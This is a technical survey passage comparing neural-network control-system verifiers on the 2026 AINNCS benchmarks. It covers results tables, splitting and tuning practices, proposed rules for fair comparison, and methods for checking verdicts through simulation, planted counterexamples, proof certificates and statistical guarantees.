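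Another way to measure tightness is to enlarge the starting set until the proof fails. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, did this with two versions of one method that differ only in the polynomials used to approximate functions such as the sigmoid. Taylor polynomials are most accurate near a single point, whereas Chebyshev polynomials spread their error over a whole range. On published instances of TORA and cruise control, the two versions' enclosures agreed to eight significant digits. On TORA's sigmoid controller, they began to differ only when the starting set was about 46 times its published width. The Taylor version failed at 76 times that width and the Chebyshev version at 102. The published instances are evidently too easy to show a difference between the two versions.

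### The 2026 results

The AINNCS results tables list verdicts and times but no measure of tightness. In the table below, V means verified, F falsified and ? unknown. A dash means the tool's table has no entry. Times are in seconds.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | V 3.2 | V 2.9 | V 0.5 | V 0.1 |
| TORA, stay in a box | V 9.0 | V 2.9 | V 65.6 | – |
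| TORA, reach, tanh output | V 2.4 | V 5.9 | V 0.1 | V 0.04 |
| TORA, reach, sigmoid | V 4.7 | V 7.1 | V 0.1 | V 0.04 |
| Unicycle | V 8.0 | V 10.5 | V 7.1 | – |
| VerticalCAS, middle, 19.5 and 22.5 ft/s | V 0.2, V 0.1 | V 0.3, V 0.4 | V 0.02, V 0.001 | – |
| VerticalCAS, middle, 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s | F 0.1 each | F 0.03 each | F under 0.001 each | – |
| VerticalCAS, worst, 19.5 ft/s | V 0.1 | V 0.3 | – | – |
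| VerticalCAS, worst, 22.5 to 28.5 ft/s (three) | F, at most 0.1 | F, at most 0.2 | – | – |
| Single pendulum | V 4.1 | V 0.6 | V 4.1 | F 0.03 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | ? 5.6 | V 67.3 | V 824.7 | – |
| Double pendulum, more robust | F 5.6 | F 1.2 | F 0.4 | – |
| Airplane | F 6.8 | F 6.1 | F 1.9 | – |
| Attitude control | V 5.2 | V 3.2 | V 7.2 | F 0.9 |
| Quadrotor | V 33.4 | V 3,465.8 | ? 9.5 | – |
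| Spacecraft docking | ? 95.0 | – | ? 7.5 | – |
| Navigation, standard network | V 411.6 | V 134.9 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust network | V 2.3 | V 22.5 | V 7.6 | V 32.6 |
| Cart-pole | V 227.2, reduced starting set | ? 6.5 | – | – |

On the full starting sets, CROWN-Reach decided 21 instances, CORA 20, JuliaReach 15 and immrax 6. CROWN-Reach decided every instance that any other tool decided. The immrax results are for continuous feedback, which treats time differently from the other tools' setup, so its pendulum verdict differs from theirs.

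JuliaReach solved six fewer instances than CROWN-Reach, but four of those were instances of the "worst" version of VerticalCAS, which JuliaReach's developers did not implement. The tool's analysis failed only on the quadrotor and the standard navigation network.

Total running times can mislead when one instance dominates them, as the results for CORA and CROWN-Reach show. On the 20 instances that both tools decided, CORA took 497 s in total and CROWN-Reach took 3,665 s, about seven times as long, although each tool was faster on ten instances. Without the quadrotor, the totals are 464 s for CORA and 199 s for CROWN-Reach, which makes CROWN-Reach more than twice as fast. The geometric mean of the 20 time ratios is less sensitive to any single instance, and it favours CORA by a factor of only 1.2.

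### Where the results differ most

On the quadrotor, CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces, with eight divisions along each of the three position coordinates and two along one velocity. The positions do not appear on the right-hand side of the plant's equations, so dividing them probably helps mainly by tightening the bounds on the network. CORA's polynomial zonotopes can more closely track how the network's output depends on the state than linear bounds can, which may be why CORA needed much less computation.

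The order reverses on the less robust double pendulum. CROWN-Reach verified it in about a minute and JuliaReach in 14 minutes, while CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 s. CORA spent almost seven minutes on the standard navigation network, so its developers were willing to allow far more than 5.6 s. The result shows that CORA's chosen settings failed on this instance, but not whether CORA could verify it with another ten minutes of splitting.

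On the navigation task, CORA took 181 times as long on the standard network as on the robust one, while CROWN-Reach took 6 times as long. CORA was faster than CROWN-Reach on the robust network but slower on the standard one, so a benchmark set with only one of these networks would have given a misleading comparison of the tools.

Docking remains unsolved on its full starting set. CORA returned "unknown" after 95 s. The 7.5 s in JuliaReach's row is for a successful proof from a smaller starting set, as is the 9.5 s for the quadrotor.

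### What a reduced starting set means

When a tool cannot prove a property from the full starting set, its developers often report a smaller set from which it can. The fraction of the full set's volume that the smaller set covers is the product of the fractions covered in each coordinate, so it shrinks quickly as the number of uncertain coordinates grows.

| Instance and tool | Fraction of each reduced width | Coordinates reduced | Fraction of volume |
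|---|---|---|---|
| Docking, JuliaReach | 50% | 2 | 25% |
| Cart-pole, CORA | 40% | 4 | 2.6% |
| Quadrotor, JuliaReach | 1% | 6 | 10⁻¹² |

Sasaki and colleagues mark CORA's cart-pole result as verified, with an asterisk, but mark JuliaReach's two results as unknown. They do this even though the docking proof covers a fraction ten times as large as the cart-pole proof does. In 2024, JuliaReach's table listed both of its small-set results as verified. A reader who compares the two years by counting check marks would conclude that JuliaReach could no longer solve two problems.

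Volume alone does not measure how close a tool is to the full result. If each piece of the quadrotor's starting set had to be as small as the one JuliaReach used, covering the whole set would take 10¹² runs of 9.5 s each, or about 300,000 years. Larger pieces may work, but the report gives only this size.

For cart-pole, three pieces per coordinate would be enough, or 81 in total. At 227 s each, they would take about five hours. However, CORA's reduced set surrounds the goal state, in which the cart stands still in the middle with the pole upright. The outer pieces start farther from this state, so they may be harder to verify than the central one.

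In the docking benchmark, the difficulty depends heavily on which part of the set is verified. JuliaReach's reduced set, at the center, has half the original range in each velocity, so four pieces of that size would cover the full set. If every piece were as easy to verify as the central one, they would take 30 s in total. The outer pieces must therefore be harder, and they include the corner where the speed is barely below the limit.

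### Splitting trades time for precision

A tool can split the full starting set into pieces small enough to analyse, but it then has to do more runs. For a smooth function, the error of a linear bound shrinks roughly with the square of the width of the range, so halving every width cuts the error of one step to about a quarter. The benefit can be much larger over many steps because each step starts from the previous step's enclosure.

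The table below shows the main splits reported in 2026. The NNV entry comes from the 2025 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, for which the tools ran on the same type of server.

| Instance | Tool | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, stay in a box | CROWN-Reach | 12 | 2.9 s |
| TORA, stay in a box | JuliaReach | 240 | 65.6 s |
| Unicycle | JuliaReach | 21 | 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum | JuliaReach | 12 | 4.1 s |
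| Single pendulum | NNV, 2025 | 1,400 | 99.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | CROWN-Reach | 225 | 67.3 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | JuliaReach | 72 | 824.7 s |
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 1,024 | 3,465.8 s |
| Navigation, standard network | CROWN-Reach | 640 | 134.9 s |
| Navigation, robust network | CROWN-Reach | 25 | 22.5 s |
| Navigation, robust network | immrax | 225 | 32.6 s |

A tool with tighter enclosures needs fewer pieces, so the number of pieces is a rough measure of tightness. Developers choose most of the splits by hand, though, and may use more than necessary. The number of pieces is also a poor guide to running time. On the double pendulum, JuliaReach used a third as many pieces as CROWN-Reach but took twelve times as long, partly because it ran the pieces one after another.

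The splits are usually uneven across dimensions. For the unicycle, JuliaReach divided the heading into seven parts and one position coordinate into three, and left the other two coordinates whole. Finding such a combination takes trial runs, which the reported time does not include. On the standard navigation network, CORA avoids some of this work by recursively splitting only the pieces on which the proof fails.

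Xie and Alanwar measured how much splitting it takes to compensate for a looser method. They used an oscillator whose damping term is a fraction, which Taylor polynomials approximate poorly over wide ranges. The Chebyshev version could handle one starting set whole, while the Taylor version had to split it into two pieces and took twice as long. On larger sets, the Taylor version needed three pieces to the Chebyshev version's two, and then four to its three. Splitting can make up for a moderate loss of tightness in a system with two variables, but it can also be used with the tighter method.

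A tool can also split the enclosure partway through a run. Akinwande and colleagues built this into CLIPPER and compared it with splitting only the starting set, using 96 pieces in both cases. Splitting during the run made the final volume 1.4 times smaller on the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on attitude control, but the average width per coordinate shrank by only 8% or 9%. The runs took 25% longer on the unicycle and 15% longer on attitude control.

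### Tuning by hand

Besides the splits, developers choose other settings for each problem. JuliaReach, for example, has an error tolerance and two settings for the order of its Taylor models. In 2026 its tolerance ranged from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking. The published time covers only the final run, not the hours or days that someone may have spent finding the settings. An engineer with a new system would also have to search for suitable settings.

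Tuning causes a different problem when researchers run other groups' tools. In their 2022 comparison, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues tried three to five settings per tool, but they knew their own tool, NNVODE, far better than the others. A developer of Flow* might have found settings that avoided some of its timeouts.

Akinwande and colleagues found such a mistake in their own study when they compared each rival tool's settings with those its developers use in the competition. They had run CORA with the same defaults on every problem. With the proper settings, CORA's verdicts stayed the same but its enclosures became smaller, so they regenerated all its results. On cruise control, however, CORA crashed with its competition setting, so they used a less precise one. They also gave immrax the same split of the unicycle's heading that CLIPPER uses.

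Even a careful group can underestimate a baseline that it implements itself. In Xie and Alanwar's first experiments, the Chebyshev version could start from sets 1.33 to 1.38 times as wide as the older Taylor version could. They then found that their Taylor version had been using error bounds 9 to 30 times larger than the true error for sigmoid-like functions. After they fixed this, the ratio fell to between 1.09 and 1.22, so most of the apparent gain had come from their weak implementation of the Taylor method.

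### Faster software or a better method

A tool can get faster from one year to the next without using a better algorithm. JuliaReach is a good test case because its settings and splits for the instances below did not change between 2025 and 2026. The table gives its times in seconds.

| Instance | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, stay in a box | 184.3 | 232.1 | 65.6 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 1,520.1 | 2,399.2 | 824.7 |
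| Single pendulum | 14.0 | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| Unicycle | 36.7 | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Navigation, robust network | 4.5 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Docking, reduced starting set | 4.0 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The first four instances ran 2.3 to 3.5 times faster in 2026. Sasaki and colleagues explain that the developers rewrote the Taylor-model libraries partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. Some of the speedup therefore restored earlier performance. Compared with 2024, the speedup is 2.8 instead of 3.5 on TORA and 1.8 instead of 2.9 on the double pendulum.

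The last three instances became 25%, 46% and 68% slower. Some of this may be chance, since CROWN-Reach's times for the two TORA reach instances changed by +33% and −22% between 2025 and 2026, although its developers report no major change. One run per year is not enough to distinguish a 25% slowdown from ordinary variation, but the 68% slowdown is probably real.

The rewrite made the same analysis run faster on some problems but did not noticeably extend what the tool can prove. JuliaReach's verdicts and reduced starting sets on these instances did not change.

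A better method should let a tool prove a property that it could not prove before, start from a larger set or use fewer pieces. CORA's progress on navigation is closer to this, since it could not verify the standard network in 2024 but did so in 2025, in 423 s with recursive splitting. Part of this gain may still have come from allowing the tool more time. Running the old and new versions with the same time limit would separate the two effects.

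### The CLIPPER comparison

The September 2026 study of CLIPPER is the most extensive recent comparison outside the competition. Akinwande and colleagues ran six tools on 12 instances from nine of the competition's problems, all converted to discrete time. The tools were CLIPPER, CORA, immrax, CROWN-Reach and two based on integer optimisation, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify.

A tool "solved" an instance if it proved a true property or, for the four instances marked false, computed an enclosure for the full horizon.

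| Tool | Solved, of 12 | Proofs, of 8 properties marked true | Instances with the smallest final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| CORA | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| immrax | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| OvertPoly | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| OVERTVerify | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 4 | 1 | 1 |

If only proofs count, CLIPPER leads CORA by one instance instead of two. One of each tool's proofs is also doubtful, because TORA's safety property appears to be false with the stated time step. No tool solved the quadrotor or docking benchmarks. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify could not run on seven instances because they accept only ReLU controllers, and the airplane benchmark was too large for them.

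CLIPPER was the fastest tool on most of the instances it solved. CORA was faster on the unicycle and on both navigation networks, where the robot's changing heading rotates the set of reachable states. CLIPPER stores each set as a box, which fits a rotated set loosely (the wrapping effect), so it has to split more. On the robust navigation network, CORA took 7.4 s and CLIPPER took 105.5 s.

CORA's enclosure had the smallest volume on six of the eight instances it solved. But volume is an especially poor measure for several of these problems. In cruise control, both accelerations start at zero, so only four of the six state variables are uncertain. The true reachable set is a four-dimensional surface in a six-dimensional space, so its volume is zero at every step. The true reachable sets for the airplane, the quadrotor and both navigation instances also have zero volume. On these five instances,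 the volume of a tool's enclosure depends heavily on how thick it is in directions where the true set has no thickness, which may have little to do with the property being verified.

CROWN-Reach's failure on cruise control is surprising, because it verifies this problem in 2.9 s in the competition and the property holds by a wide margin. The failure probably comes from changes to the tool rather than to the problem, since the other five tools all proved the discrete-time version. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues modified its source code to replace the continuous integration in Flow* with one Euler step per control period. However, they kept the settings that CROWN-Reach's developers had chosen for continuous time.

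A calculation for cruise control shows how this could make the enclosure grow. One Euler step of 0.1 s changes the acceleration a to a − 0.2a, plus other terms, so an error in a should shrink to 0.8 of its size. But if the tool keeps that error as a plain interval and adds the two terms separately, the errors cannot cancel, and the interval grows by a factor of 1.2. Over 50 steps, the interval grows by a factor of about 9,000. It is unclear whether this happened, because the study uses the same symbol for a program error and for an enclosure that is too loose. Either way, the failure occurred in the modified version and is weak evidence about the tool that its developers maintain.

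The comparison also leaves CLIPPER's neuron splitting untested. The tool can split individual neurons into active and inactive cases, as well as split sets of states, but it never split a neuron on these problems. Akinwande and colleagues explain that most of the error came from the plant. On the unicycle, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons could be either active or inactive in the first pass. Larger networks would be needed to show whether neuron splitting helps.

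### Should the competition rank its tools?

The organisers of AINNCS aim to present the range of existing tools, not to rank them. They argue that a single report cannot fully show each tool's strengths. The compromises made in choosing the problems are another reason to be cautious about ranking. A ranking would also discourage developers from entering a tool that solves only part of the set or a slightly different problem. Under VNN-COMP's scoring, immrax would get 40 points for its four proofs in the table above and lose 300 for its two "falsified" verdicts. Those verdicts disagree with the other tools' results because immrax analyses a different system.

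The argument for an official ranking is that readers will rank the tools anyway. Engineers have to choose a tool, and researchers have to decide which one to improve on. Without official rules, they count check marks and add up times, which has the problems described above. A scored competition has to set a time limit, define the problem exactly and penalise wrong answers. These rules would make the results easier to interpret, even for readers who ignore the ranking.

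The ranking of the leading tools depends strongly on the time limit. The table shows how many of the 23 instances each tool decided within each of three possible limits, based on the 2026 times and full starting sets.

| Limit per instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 21 | 15 |

CORA leads under the shortest time limit, ties with CROWN-Reach at ten minutes, and trails it under the longest. Developers would also choose different settings if they knew the limit in advance. An official ranking based on the present results would therefore order the top two tools arbitrarily. It would be better to first set common time limits and publish the counts for each, then rank the tools overall only once the benchmark set includes problems that nobody has tuned for.

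### Rules for a fair comparison

1. Give every tool the same system, specification and treatment of time. List results for any other version in a separate table.
2. Set the time limit before the runs begin. For each "unknown", record whether the tool ran out of time, crashed, lacked a feature or produced an enclosure that was too loose.
3. Count proofs and counterexamples separately, and also give totals in which each problem has the same weight.
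4. Repeat each run at least five times and report the spread. State the number of cores, the use of a graphics processor and whether the time includes compilation.
5. Publish all settings and splits, together with the result for the tool's default settings. Include the time spent on automatic searches for better ones.
6. Ask the developers of each rival tool to check its configuration before publication. If the study modifies a tool, give the modified version its own name.
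7. Measure tightness at the same moments for all tools, in the quantities that the property restricts. For cruise control, this means the gap between the cars minus the required distance.
8. Report a reduced starting set as a partial result, with its location and its share of the volume. Where possible, find the largest set that works by repeated halving of the interval between a success and a failure.
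9. Test at least some instances that no developer has seen, with the settings fixed beforehand.

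## Checking that a reported verdict is correct

At least one verdict in the 2026 competition report is doubtful. The results table lists immrax's result on attitude control as "falsified", but the text describes it as verified. For the single pendulum, which immrax did falsify, Sasaki and colleagues plot a simulated run that misses the safe set, but for attitude control they plot only an enclosure. Akinwande and colleagues later ran a modified immrax on a discrete-time version of the problem, and it proved the property in 20 s. This evidence is indirect, because discrete time changes the system, but the text is more likely to be right than the table. The report's closing discussion still cites attitude control as a case where continuous feedback changes the outcome, a conclusion that probably rests on an error in the table. A single starting state from which the controller fails would confirm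 the "falsified" verdict, because anyone could simulate it.

### How a verdict goes wrong

| Cause | Example | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the tool | a shared library mishandles one type of layer | a problem with a known answer |
| Rounding | a small number vanishes when the tool adds it to a large one | interval arithmetic, or a proof that another program checks |
| Faulty network conversion | TORA without the offset of 10 | the original network's output at a few states |
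| Misread specification | the quadrotor reaches its height band but need not stay there | a second reading by the proposer |
| Error in the results table | attitude control, probably | the archived output of the run |

Bugs and rounding errors can make a tool's computation wrong. If the network was converted badly or the specification was misread, even a correct computation gives a verdict on a different problem from the one intended.

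### Simulating against the enclosure

One trajectory outside a tool's enclosure proves that something is wrong. The easiest check is to simulate from the corners and random points of the starting set and compare each run with the enclosure at many times. The simulation should use the proposer's original network file, because an error in the tool's converted copy would affect both the simulation and the enclosure, and the comparison could miss it.

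Comparing simulations with the enclosure can catch bugs that comparing them with the property misses. In TORA's safety problem, the limit is ±2, and the cart's position swings between roughly −0.9 and 0.9. If a bug shrank the enclosure to ±0.7, the tool would still report "verified" and every simulation would still satisfy the property, but the simulations would leave the enclosure, revealing the bug.

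Passing this test is weak evidence. If one starting state in a thousand leads outside the enclosure, 1,000 random runs have a 37% chance of missing all such states, and 3,000 runs have a 5% chance.

### Comparing tools

In 2026, whenever one tool proved a property from the full starting set, at least one other tool proved it too. No other tool confirmed CORA's cart-pole proof or JuliaReach's docking proof, both of which used reduced starting sets.

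Agreement between tools is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct when the tools share code. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) found in *SoundnessBench* that two network verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, had wrongly verified properties of the same networks. Both relied on auto_LiRPA, a library for linear bound propagation, which gave wrong bounds for some average-pooling layers. CROWN-Reach uses the same library, though the competition's controllers have no pooling layers. NNVODE, by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, uses CORA's methods for nonlinear neural ODEs, so the two tools cannot fully check each other's results on those models.

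The lack of a contradicting result from another tool is also weak evidence that a verdict is correct. In the 2023 VNN-COMP, the verifier Marabou reported "verified" on every instance of one benchmark, and no entrant found a counterexample to any of them. Zhou and colleagues report that these claims later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

When two tools disagree, the first step is to check that they treat time the same way. If they do, a VNN-COMP rule that Ladner and colleagues describe can help. A tool that claims a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. Earlier editions accepted inputs that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the original property while another "violated" a slightly relaxed version, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input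 must meet its limits exactly. If the output conditions hold only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool that claimed the violation keeps its points, but the result no longer counts against tools that claimed a proof.

Under this rule, a penalty does not always mean that a tool reported a false proof. Agate, a new entrant, received 955 penalties in 2026, which its developer attributes largely to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

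### Confirming a counterexample

An ordinary numerical solver approximates a trajectory in finite steps and estimates its error without bounding it. The error rarely matters when a run goes far outside the safe set, but it can matter when the run barely crosses a limit or when errors grow along the way. In an extreme example, simulating TORA with Euler steps of 0.5 s makes the cart miss a goal that it reaches in the exact solution.

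A tool can prove that a simulated violation is real by applying reachability analysis to the simulation's starting state alone. Because the starting set is a single point, the enclosure is thin, and its width comes only from the bound on the numerical error. If the whole enclosure is outside the safe set at some moment, the true trajectory is too. CORA and JuliaReach do this, while CROWN-Reach relies on the simulation alone.

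In the airplane problem, the airplane must keep its sideways position between −1 and 1 and its three angles between −1 and 1 rad for 2 s.

1. Start at the corner where the three velocities and the three angles all equal 1 and everything else is zero.
2. Compute the initial sideways speed, which is sin ψ [vₓ cos θ + (v_y sin φ + v_z cos φ) sin θ] + cos ψ (v_y cos φ − v_z sin φ). With every value equal to 1, this is 0.841 × 1.703 − 0.540 × 0.301 = 1.27. At that speed the airplane would leave the band after 0.79 s.
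3. Simulate the loop with the original network and note when the position passes 1. JuliaReach's result puts this within 0.7 s, so the sideways speed must rise along the way.
4. Use the position as evidence, not the angles. The angles start exactly at their limit, so a simulated angle of 1.0000001 could be a real violation or a numerical error. The position crosses its limit at about one unit per second or more, so it soon exceeds the limit by far more than a good solver's error.
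5. Compare the other tools. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all report a violation.
6. Enclose the single trajectory, including the network's output at each reading, until the whole enclosure lies beyond 1.

The remaining risk is that all three groups started from the same wrong equations or network file. Publishing the starting state, the time and the violated limit lets the proposer check for such an error too.

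### Rounding

Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it cancels the two large numbers first. Jia and Rinard (2020) systematically exploited such rounding errors in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They searched for inputs that break properties a verifier had "proved", and built networks that cause another kind of verifier to give wrong results.

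Even if a verifier accounts for its own rounding, its verdict may be wrong for the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish between bounding a network's output in exact arithmetic and bounding its output on the hardware where it is deployed. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour, and with these they got wrong verdicts from every verifier they tested.

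Another approach is to verify the network's code, including its actual floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight program verifiers on 912 instances with known answers and found that 3% of all runs, conclusive or not, gave a wrong verdict. Of the 1,018 definite answers, 225 (22%) were wrong, and 121 of those came from one tool, CBMC.

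For the AINNCS controllers, rounding is probably the least likely cause of a wrong verdict. In the docking benchmark, at the corner with the smallest margin, an error of about 0.06 N in each thrust would use up that margin, and ordinary rounding errors should be thousands of times smaller. A tool can account for rounding in the deployed controller by slightly enlarging its enclosure of the network's output. This would not help against a network built to exploit rounding, because rounding may change that network's output by a large amount.

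### Hidden counterexamples

A false "verified" can go unnoticed if no tool falsifies the property. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained 26 small networks with violations they had planted. Part of the training pushed each network to misclassify chosen inputs by a narrow margin. The rest trained it to correctly classify inputs found by an automated attack, which repeatedly changes an input in the direction that brings the network closest to an error.

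They then ran much stronger attacks, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the counterexamples that these attacks failed to find. This left 206 instances with known but hidden counterexamples. They added ordinary instances so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

The table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from percentages. Where an entry has two numbers, each is for a different way of splitting the problem.

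| Verifier | Hidden-counterexample instances it supports | False "verified" |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 206 | 10 or 7 |
| NeuralSAT | 206 | 10 or 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 |

The test cases led auto_LiRPA's developers to the pooling bug, which they fixed. The library had treated every pooling window as moving by its own width, and it gave no warning when one didn't.

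VNN-COMP now includes a version of this benchmark. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance had a counterexample, so developers who read the description knew that "verified" was always wrong. In the 2026 version, five tools each proved 14 of the 60 properties. α,β-CROWN falsified 45, so the best tools can now find most of the counterexamples. It received a penalty on the remaining instance, although its team had proposed the benchmark.

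A second VNN-COMP benchmark encodes 100 logical formulas as networks, and half of the formulas are known to have a solution while the other half are known to have none. CORA received one penalty on it, and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, received 14. Such tests matter more as AI writes more of the tools. Vibecheck, which its developers created with Claude Code in two months, came second overall in 2026 with no incorrect results.

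The AINNCS set has no comparable test, since a few simulations expose its false properties. But a proposer could plant a hidden violation in the single pendulum's controller with five extra ReLU neurons. They would add

M · ReLU(1 − 1000(|θ − θ*| + |θ' − ω*|))

to the torque, where (θ*, ω*) is a chosen starting state. Four neurons compute the absolute values and the fifth computes the outer ReLU. The extra torque is zero except in a tiny region that covers about one part in 17,500 of the starting set. A thousand random simulations would miss it with a probability of 94%, and an attack that follows slopes would get no hint from outside the region. The proposer would choose M large enough to push the pendulum out of its band and confirm the violation with an enclosure of that one trajectory. Any tool that then reports "verified" has a fault. The large weights would be easy to spot, though,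 so a trained version would be a fairer test.

### Proofs that another program can check

A violating trajectory is evidence for "falsified", but users normally have to trust the tool when it reports "verified". Some network verifiers also produce a proof certificate, which a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes such a certificate for the verifier Marabou. Marabou splits the problem into a tree of cases according to whether neurons are active, and the certificate records this tree. For each final case, it lists multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. For instance, adding x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2 gives x + y ≤ 3, which contradicts x + y ≥ 4. The checker follows the tree and recomputes these sums. If numerical errors caused a false "verified", the check fails in one of the cases and the user gets a warning.

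Certificates can be very large, because nobody knows a way to guarantee short proofs for properties that hold. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for shortening them. The checker must also be correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces it with a checker that has formal guarantees, written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover.

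The alternative is to prove the verifier's own code correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for the part of the tool VERAPAK that divides a problem into pieces. The external verifiers that analyse the pieces still need their own guarantees.

Network certificates apply directly to some closed-loop problems. One VNN-COMP benchmark combines the plant, the controller and a safety certificate in a single network. The property to prove is that no step leads out of a safe region, so a proof for one step covers all later steps. For the AINNCS problems, a certificate would also have to cover the plant's continuous motion. It could list the enclosure at each time step, a rough set containing the motion during the step, and the bounds on the network. The checker would then confirm each step without repeating the search for step sizes and splits. With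 CROWN-Reach's 1,024 pieces and 50 control periods, the quadrotor would need at least 51,200 such checks. Ladner and colleagues name proofs as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP, but AINNCS participants are not asked to provide them.

### Statistical guarantees

GoTube's enclosures come from random samples, and its 2024 results had a confidence level of 90%. If someone repeated the whole computation many times with new samples, at least 90% of the resulting sets would contain every trajectory, not just 90% of them. The user cannot tell whether a particular run produced a set that misses some trajectories.

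The risk of an invalid enclosure grows with the number of proofs in a results table. With 15 independent proofs at 90% confidence each, the probability that all 15 enclosures are valid is only guaranteed to be at least 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. If an enclosure is invalid, the property may still hold, but it has not been proved. With a deterministic tool, all 15 enclosures are valid if the method and code are correct.

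VNN-COMP also mixes these guarantees. NNV and n2v can use a statistical method on large networks. SobolBox returns "verified" when its samples suggest that no violation exists, a method its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". On one benchmark of 21 instances, SobolBox received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool, and two penalties for wrong answers. A results table should therefore list statistical verdicts in a separate column with their confidence level, and label sampling results without a stated confidence as "no violation found".
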